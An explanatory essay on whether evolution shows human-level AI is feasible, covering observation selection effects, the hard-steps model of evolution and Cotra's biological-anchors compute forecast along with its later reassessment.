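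The argument from problem difficulty doesn't depend on a particular amount of computing power, but it assumes that engineers are at least roughly as good at the problem as evolution was. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this assumption must come from outside evolution, for example from the record of AI research. They also note that anyone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would already believe engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

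In the talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success at solving a problem as an upper limit on that problem's difficulty. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never produced. If intelligent search is usually faster than blind search, a problem that evolution solved should be well within people's reach. But the size of this advantage may vary between problems.

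### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve, even though it evolved on Earth. To show why, Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, many simple designs for intelligence work, small improvements lead all the way from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent beings.

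Whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely, everyone who asks how likely it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds with observers are ever observed. The same bias applies to every step that intelligence required, so the origin of life, complex cells and neurons could all have been flukes.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably find ourselves on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is not that hard to evolve. The same inference does not work for intelligence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligent life had never evolved.

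### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

How much our existence tells us depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a thought experiment. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

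The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in rooms 1 to 10, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%, because you are 100 times more likely to be there under heads.

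The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories with more people in your situation. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times more likely than heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number then shifts the odds toward heads by the same factor, making them even again.

| Probability of heads | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
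| Before you learn your room number | 50% | About 1% |
| After you learn it is between 1 and 10 | About 99% | 50% |

Shulman gives an example that makes self-indication look natural. A radio station tosses a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. The comparison is imperfect because people who aren't called still exist and can notice that their phones are silent.

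The two rules lead to different conclusions about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If we reason as random members of the group of all evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence either way, because every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. With self-indication, if both of Shulman and Bostrom's possibilities start out equally likely, the one in which intelligence evolves easily becomes about 10^1000 times more likely than the other, because it contains more planets with people like us by the same factor.

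Self-indication favours the hypothesis that intelligence arises fairly reliably but typically takes billions of years. It gives less support to even easier evolution, because if intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

Many people are suspicious of such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that the same rule makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as this had any initial chance of being true. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to self-indication, but he gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and relied mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain in detail.

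### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Someone who accepts only self-sampling can still learn from events that our existence did not require. Suppose two theories seem equally likely, one that sonar evolves on 1% of planets like ours and the other that it evolves on 100%. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second theory 100 times more likely than the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors.

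The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless have large nervous systems and good memories, and they can use tools. Our lineage split from the crow lineage more than 300 million years ago and from the elephant lineage about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

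Evolution therefore produced complex learning and tool use several times from a very simple start. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving a crow's intelligence from a worm's nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck. This matters for AI because much of the evolution of brains happened between those two points.

However, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Eyes evolved separately in many groups, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of early neurons may have been essential for intelligence and extremely improbable. This would be less of a concern if comb jellies evolved their neurons independently, but biologists have not settled whether they did.

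An animal's brain, such as an octopus's, may also work in a way that evolution can't extend to human-level reasoning, just as engineers could not extend Deep Blue's methods from chess to most other tasks.

Finally, the fact that no other living species has reached human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last stage of evolving it was hard. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool user and driven many animals to extinction.

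### The timing of hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the Sun will keep shining. On current estimates, the Earth will support complex life for about 5.5 billion years in all, and people appeared after 4.4 billion of them. The similarity is odd because a star's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and gravity, which have no obvious connection with the speed of evolution.

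*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates how rarely unrelated timescales agree. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of the Earth's orbital period.

Carter reasoned that the typical time for intelligence to evolve is probably much shorter or much longer than a star's lifetime. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it is much longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and it evolves only just in time on the few that do, as it did on ours. He therefore concluded that intelligent life is rare.

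This counts against the evolutionary argument, but the same model implies a limit on how many hard steps there were. A hard step is an innovation so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom explain the limit with an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people try to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about those who open all five within an hour.

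| Lock | Average time without a limit | Average time among those who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | About 36 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left at the end | | 14 minutes |

Only about one person in 10,000 succeeds. Among those who do, the four-dial lock takes as long as the five-dial lock, although it is ten times easier. When a lock usually takes far more than an hour, it is about equally likely to open in any minute. Making it even harder reduces the number of successes but hardly affects when they happen. The hard locks and the time left over therefore each take up a roughly equal share of the hour on average.

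In the same way, if intelligence requires n hard steps and a planet is habitable for L years, about L/(n + 1) years should be left when intelligence appears. The chance of completing all the steps by time t is proportional to t^n. So of the planets that produce intelligence within 5.5 billion years, the share that do so within 4.4 billion is (4.4/5.5)^n, or 0.8^n.

| Hard steps | Average time left | Share of successful planets as early as Earth |
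|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 12 | 420 million years | 7% |
| 20 | 260 million years | 1% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 1 in 5 billion |

Carter first estimated one or two hard steps, because people then expected the Earth to remain habitable for another 4 billion years. Using newer estimates of about 1 billion years, he raised the number of steps to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues cite other estimates, ranging from four to twelve, in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021).

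The answer also depends on which interval one measures. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) get 3.9 steps from the time the Earth has left but 12.5 from the roughly 400 million years that life took to appear. They also note that researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953 to explain cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell. The predicted pattern of timing has held up for cancer.

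The model also implies that there was probably at most one hard step after the human and chimpanzee lines split, about 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the other six could have fallen anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million years is 6 × 6 million / 4.4 billion, or less than 1%.

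Hard steps early in evolution are no obstacle to AI engineers, who do not need to reinvent the genetic code or the complex cell. But Shulman concludes from the shortage of recent hard steps that there might be little warning between AI with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee and AI with those of a person.

However, the timing limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 fits Earth's history about as well as one with odds of one in a hundred. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues showed that the evidence never rules out a step for being too improbable, because observers will always find that it happened.

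The timing of evolution on Earth also doesn't reveal how often evolution reaches a dead end. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but few kinds might be able to develop into a human-level brain. If the first kind to appear took over every niche, most planets would be stuck with one that can't. On the lucky planets, the timing of evolution would look normal. Engineers could also get stuck with a design that doesn't scale, but they can start again with another.

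### The dispute over whether there were any hard steps

Carter assumed that if intelligence were easy to evolve, nothing in particular would have delayed it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that conditions on Earth caused the delay. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also could not evolve until there was enough oxygen, though they needed much less. On this account, each step may have been likely once conditions allowed it.

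These steps are called hard mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. A successful innovation may take over its niche and prevent a repeat, or change the planet so that a repeat becomes impossible. A step may also have happened more than once, with the other origins leaving no trace. For example, the ancestor of all plants and most algae gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium, more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out, nobody would have suspected a second case.

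If this account is right, it greatly strengthens the evolutionary argument. Intelligence would not have been a fluke, and the billions of years it took would mostly reflect slow changes in the atmosphere, which AI developers can ignore. But Mills and colleagues present the account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted. The account also requires that the environmental changes were likely.

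Hanson replied to the 2024 version in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?* He granted that any particular step might have been waiting for the right conditions, but objected that the new account makes it a coincidence that the big steps are roughly evenly spaced and that the time Earth has left is about as long as the gaps between them. The five steps that Mills and colleagues consider are on average 840 million years apart, and about a billion years remain.

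The even spacing is weaker support for Hanson than it seems. Hard steps would happen at random times, so the longest of a handful of gaps would typically be around ten times the shortest, but the actual gaps differ only two- or threefold. The similarity between the gaps and the time left is harder to dismiss, as is the apparent absence of aliens. If intelligence evolves easily, something else must usually stop civilisations from spreading visibly through space.

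Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend the idea of hard steps but reduce the list to two: the genetic code and symbolic language. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, and in cells the code contains the instructions for building the interpreter. The two must therefore appear together and stay matched despite the constant threat of errors and cheating. The researchers call this a conjecture, and their game theory shows how such a transition could be hard but does not show that it was.

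If they are right, language is the obvious candidate for the one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. AI developers did not have to repeat that step, because language models learned from text that people had already written.

### What working AI systems add

Shulman separates evidence about how hard the problems of AI are from evidence about how good engineers are at solving them. Evolution provides evidence only about how hard the problems are. In 2010 there was little evidence about how good engineers were at solving them, and Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

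There is now far more evidence for the premise that engineers can solve problems that evolution solved, and no observation selection effect distorts it. People would exist to ask whether AI is feasible even if every AI project had failed, so AI's successes, like sonar, support the premise directly.

Recent advances in AI also make it much less plausible that workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom could use chess programs as an example of an ability that does not carry over to other tasks. By late 2026, general-purpose models could prove theorems, write software and control robots.

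The inheritance objection limits this argument, since the systems that copied nothing from people, such as AlphaZero, have much narrower abilities than language models. Some ability that machines still lack, such as judging which experiments are worth running, may also depend on a design that is very hard to find. But as machines become able to do more, the case that AI is feasible depends less on evidence from evolution.

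The argument from evolution doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive. Birds showed the ancient Greeks that flight was possible, but the Wright brothers didn't fly an aeroplane until 1903. Chalmers avoided the problem by defining "before long" as "within centuries". He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100 and would have been surprised to see it within three decades, but neither estimate follows from his two premises.

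Unlike the argument from problem difficulty, the argument from evolutionary algorithms includes a quantity from which a date could be calculated, the computation needed to repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that even a century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not provide enough computation, unless engineers could make the search vastly more efficient than natural selection.

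## Forecasts from the computation evolution used

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the evolution of the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate and used it to help forecast when AI would transform the world. Many people in AI safety relied on her report, which gave a median date of about 2050. That date now looks roughly 20 years too late, mostly because of her assumption about how fast AI methods would improve, not her figures for evolution.

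### Counting neurons and worms

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons because an evolutionary algorithm uses most of its computation to test candidates. To test a candidate brain, a computer has to simulate it developing, learning and acting. They left out bacteria, which far outnumber animals, because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell.

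About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (about 100,000), insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. The human population before farming was under 10 million, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total, so people make almost no difference to the estimate.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

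| Type of simulation | FLOP per second for each neuron |
|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, in outline | 1 to 10 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million |
| Neurons divided into many separate compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 |

To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. With the cheapest simulation, it would need

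10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP per second × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP per second

and with the most detailed one, 10^44. Shulman and Bostrom's paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is 1,000 times too small, apparently because of a slip in the arithmetic.

The error makes the goal seem closer. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring the speed to about 10^31 FLOP per second, which just reaches the printed figure but is 1,000 times lower than the corrected one.

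Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, based her estimate on nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. She assumed that 10^21 animals of about this size were alive at any time. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she credited each animal with 10,000 FLOP per second. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. The total is

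10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

By her estimates, the 7 billion people alive in 2020 did about as much computation as all the nematodes. But there were no people for nearly all of those 600 million years, so she used the nematode figure for the whole period.

The two estimates are closer than they look, because Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds and Cotra's is a total. A computer running at 10^34 FLOP per second for a year would do 3 × 10^41 FLOP, three times Cotra's figure. The agreement is not very reassuring, however, because Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed simulation would need ten billion times more computation, and we can't learn from the history of life how much detail is necessary. The dispute over when nervous systems evolved hardly matters by comparison, since choosing 745 million years over 580 million raises the total by less than a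 third.

### Turning the estimate into a date

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She needed to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how quickly the amount developers could buy would grow. Nobody knew how much computation 2020 methods would need, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors.

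The evolution anchor is the 10^41 FLOP that animal nervous systems performed in our evolutionary past. It is the right figure if engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. Cotra estimated that the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second and counted the first 32 years, or about a billion seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She thought this was far too low an estimate of the computation needed to produce transformative AI. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used 10^23 FLOP in 2019 at a cost of about $1 million. If ten times as much were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

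AI systems also needed much more experience than people. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 of these 32-year lifetimes, and AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Cotra therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000. She then lowered the probability she gave to amounts of computation that companies had already tried or could easily have afforded, which raised the median to 10^28.

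Three more anchors are based on a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra expected it to need 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought the designs of 2020 were less efficient. The computation needed to train it depends on the horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the network. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for a skill like running a company. Training takes about 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon, on Cotra's central assumptions.

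| Anchor | Median computation with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, typical horizon of 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, typical horizon of 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, typical horizon of a year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor | No estimate | 10% |

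The weights are Cotra's judgements of how likely each anchor is to be right.

To get dates, she assumed that better methods would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the American economy. On these assumptions, the largest training run in 2050 would be equivalent to 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, about 10^13 times the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar.

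This is more than the medians of the first four anchors in the table, which have 65% of the weight, and less than those of the last two. The real requirement could be well above or below any median, so the resulting probability is lower than 65%. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives the probability as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

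The evolution anchor had little influence on that date. Cotra assumed that hardware could become at most a million times cheaper and that methods for this anchor could improve at most 100,000-fold, so progress in the forecast slows after 2050. Using the evolution anchor alone, the chance of affording transformative AI reaches 50% only around 2090 and then barely rises. The anchor has a weight of 10%, so it adds about 5 percentage points to the probability for the whole century. Replacing 10^41 with an impossibly large number would cut the 78% to about 73% and hardly change the median.

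The evolution estimate was mainly meant to set an upper limit on the computation transformative AI would need. Karnofsky defended the method on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of its critics' points about its weaknesses. If 10^41 FLOP would almost certainly be enough, even someone very pessimistic about AI methods should expect transformative AI once that much computation is affordable. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that it would be enough.

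### What the estimate might leave out

An upper limit is only useful if it isn't too low, so most critics looked for computation that Cotra had left out. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the criticisms and tried to measure their effects.

| What the estimate covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Animal nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Extra for a world as detailed as the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 |
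| Extra for a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere | 4 × 10^29 |
| Upper bound from sunlight, at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 |
| Computation that sunlight could have powered (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60, printed as 10^70 |

The forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the surroundings too. His two examples add almost nothing to 10^41, but each covers a single shared world with limited detail. Giving the environment as much computation as all the animals in it would only double the total. That would provide 20 billion FLOP per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface, or one computer capable of running Minecraft for every 25 square metres.

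However, the same computation divided among 10^21 worms comes to 10,000 FLOP per second each, which is far too little to simulate the soil around every worm. If the rerun needed that much detail, it could take many powers of ten more computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that this detail would be needed. They thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Such an environment might also test an animal's abilities with far less computation than simulating its whole life.

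*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection furthest. Natural selection acts on DNA, and an animal's genes survive or disappear depending on its heart, its gut and its surroundings as well as its brain. The essay therefore counts every atom, at one operation per second:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for everything else × 10^16 seconds

The essay gives the result as 10^70, but its numbers multiply to 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt also noticed this and thought 10^70 was probably a typing error. Either amount of computation is far out of reach, but engineers would need that much only if they had to copy evolution in molecular detail. According to the essay, there is little reason to think they would have to, because they can learn from existing brains.

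Erdil started from energy instead. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, and Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Together these cap the amount of computation that could have happened on Earth. After large deductions for waste, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body, since a person presumably gets more computation out of a joule than the planet does. Their upper bound was 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's estimate.

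The bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP depends on guesses about biology, so it isn't a physical limit. A person uses about 100 watts and, on Cotra's figures, does 10^15 FLOP per second. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would power 4 × 10^46 FLOP, two million times the bound. A gap that large is plausible, because plants capture only about a thousandth of the sunlight and animals eat only part of what plants produce.

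Evolution on Earth may also have been unusually lucky to produce intelligence, and we would observe that success however unlikely it was (the observation selection effect). Erdil thought correcting for this would raise the estimate of the computation required by at most a factor of a million.

Other corrections would lower the estimate. Shulman and Bostrom note that natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and that an animal that dies young gets little benefit from being able to learn. An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation that would save, but suggested it might be 5, 10 or even 25 powers of ten. A saving of 25 powers of ten would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^16, which a gaming card can do in under two minutes. Experience has clearly ruled out savings that large at the low end of the estimates,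 but not savings of 5 or 10 powers of ten.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that evolution used so much computation because natural selection is wasteful, and that engineers don't need to use as much. He expected AI to advance through new kinds of algorithms that nobody could predict by extrapolating from those of 2020. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account of his argument, Cotra's approach is like assuming that early chess programs and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA could have matched AlphaGo and GPT-3 with enough computation.

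Cotra agreed that engineers could do better than evolution. By her estimates, all the animals alive at one time together perform 10^25 FLOP per second, so training AlphaStar took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Instead it played StarCraft II better than almost everyone. Cotra also saw obvious ways to use less computation than evolution did. Animal populations grow as large as their food supply allows, whether or not an efficient search would need that many animals. Survival also depends heavily on luck, so it is an unreliable test of a brain.

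These points strengthen the case for treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit, but they remove any reason to expect the compute actually needed to be close to it. The lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP is a natural lower limit, 17 orders of magnitude below the upper one.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions Cotra's report doesn't make. Cotra claimed only that the methods of 2020 could probably be made to work with an amount of computation between the two limits, not that developers would use them. If someone finds a better method, transformative AI will arrive sooner.

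Carl Shulman and others replied that researchers tend to find better algorithms soon after the computation to run them becomes available. If so, a lack of new ideas would rarely delay progress for long. AlexNet fits this pattern, since its decades-old ideas became useful once graphics chips were fast enough.

Yudkowsky also distrusted Cotra's median date, which was 32 years away. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, describes his suspicion that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away, a pattern the writer Charles Platt had observed. In an imagined debate in Yudkowsky's essay, Cotra's side answers that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too.

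### What fits in a genome

A genome is too small to store what a brain knows, which is a stronger reason not to treat evolution as a giant training run. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters. Each pair has four possible values and so holds two bits, which gives the whole genome 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 10^14 connections. Recording even one bit about each would take 10^14 bits, about 17,000 times more than the genome can hold. The mouse genome is about the same size as ours, although a mouse's brain is far smaller.

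Evolution therefore can't have set the strength of each connection. The genome contains instructions for growing a brain, including its general layout, the rules by which experience changes its connections, and some built-in preferences. Each animal sets most of the strengths by learning, and what it has learned is lost when it dies unless it can teach others. Natural selection depends only on how many offspring the animal left.

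Training a neural network sets the strength of every connection, so it is more like a childhood than like evolution. Researchers play the role of evolution when they try out network designs and training methods and keep the ones that succeed. On this view, 10^41 FLOP is the computation needed to design a good learner by blind trial and error, and the lifetime anchor is the computation needed to teach one that already exists.

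The division isn't exact because, as Karpathy argued, pre-training also gives a language model general ways of learning, which is part of what evolution did.

Cotra's genome anchor estimates how much computation engineers would need if they searched, as evolution did, for a short recipe. It assumes a model with 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte of the genome, that still does as much computation as a brain. Each test of a recipe would take years of simulated experience, because the aim is to find something that learns well over a long time. The total is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, 30 million times less than the evolution anchor.

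Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a model soon, because it would have to use each parameter millions of times per step, whereas ordinary networks use each one between one and 100 times. She also calculated that if this approach worked, training a model that could learn new games as well as a mouse can would cost only about $2 million, yet nobody had done it.

Developers have since found a way to get some of this learning ability without repeating evolution's search. By November 2026 the best language models could work out the rules of most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. These models were ordinary large networks trained mainly on text and problems with checkable answers.

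### How the forecast went wrong

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what happened. It drew on John Crox's test of a later version of her model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and Epoch's projections for the next few years. The key measure is effective compute, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the improvement in methods.

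| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Improvement in methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Cotra expected effective compute to grow that fast in total, but computation alone grew at that rate. She was close on how fast spending would rise and prices would fall, so she largely foresaw the boom in data centres. About three-quarters of her error, measured in powers of ten, came from underestimating how fast methods would improve.

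Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had studied least. She relied mainly on research by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, because researchers can't directly reduce the computation needed for a system that nobody has built yet. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without her adjustment, the AlexNet trend implies that efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year.

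Some critics had noticed the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained in passing that the estimate rested on one paper about image recognition. In 2022, with two more years of data available, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research predicted faster progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated key growth rates as fixed numbers.

The forecast date depends strongly on how fast effective compute grows. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, the network with a horizon of about nine hours, needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 3 × 10^11 times what AlphaStar used. Starting from AlphaStar's level in 2020, effective compute would reach that amount in about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later because she expected growth to slow.

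Crox's calculation gave a similar answer. It used Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to Cotra's framework. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in about 2030.

At 10.7-fold growth a year, even the evolution anchor would be within reach by about 2037, about ten years after the anchor with a 32-second horizon. Budgets can't keep growing that fast for so long, so 2037 is not a serious forecast. But faster growth does make the choice of anchor less important. A gap of ten powers of ten between anchors takes about 18 years to close at the rate Cotra assumed and about ten at the measured rate.

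METR's time horizon measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change during training helped. Alexander confuses the two in thinking that AI's performance on long tasks has ruled out the anchor with the shortest horizon, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the world. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next fragment of text, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, yet by July 2026 the best could often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours. That favours the short-horizon anchor, which rests on the assumption that skills learned over short periods carry over to longer ones.

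Yudkowsky's record is mixed. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm had replaced the old one by early 2026, and that progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky also said transformative AI would probably come well before 2050, because researchers would find a faster method if the existing one was slow. He now looks right about the date, although the existing method turned out to be fast.

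### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. By Cotra's figures, 10^26 FLOP is 100 times the computation one brain does while growing up, but only as much as evolution did in ten seconds. Engineers have plainly not needed as much computation as evolution used to produce what these models can do, although the models also learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

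Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This fits the view that Cotra was mainly wrong about methods, and suggests that even an estimate of threefold improvement a year may be too low.

If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 7 × 10^28 FLOP would have with 2020 methods. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 and about 140 times below the next anchor. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so the lifetime anchor was probably somewhat too low. Cotra gave it half as much weight as the evolution anchor, but it was much closer to the amount of computation that produced useful general-purpose AI.

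Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake as Cotra. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

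Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

These were forecasts of revenue and test scores over months rather than decades. An AI could reach 94% on a mathematics benchmark long before it could do most jobs, so we can't infer from Todd's results that forecast dates for transformative AI are too late by a similar amount. But informed people's recent errors were mostly underestimates, which is a reason to take early dates more seriously.

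Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten, serious opinion in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expected current methods to hit a dead end. Models have since solved famous open problems and reached the top of METR's scale, and both developments favour the earlier part of the range. The 2030 estimate still depends on budgets growing and methods improving at their recent pace. It also assumes that enough computation will produce every ability transformative AI needs, including some that the models of 2026 still lack, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

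## The rise of humans and the time machines take to cross the human range

Forecasts like Cotra's assume that AI's abilities improve fairly steadily as computation grows. Human evolution suggests that progress can be much more abrupt. For more than 500 million years, no animal built a machine. Humans landed on the Moon only about six million years after their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

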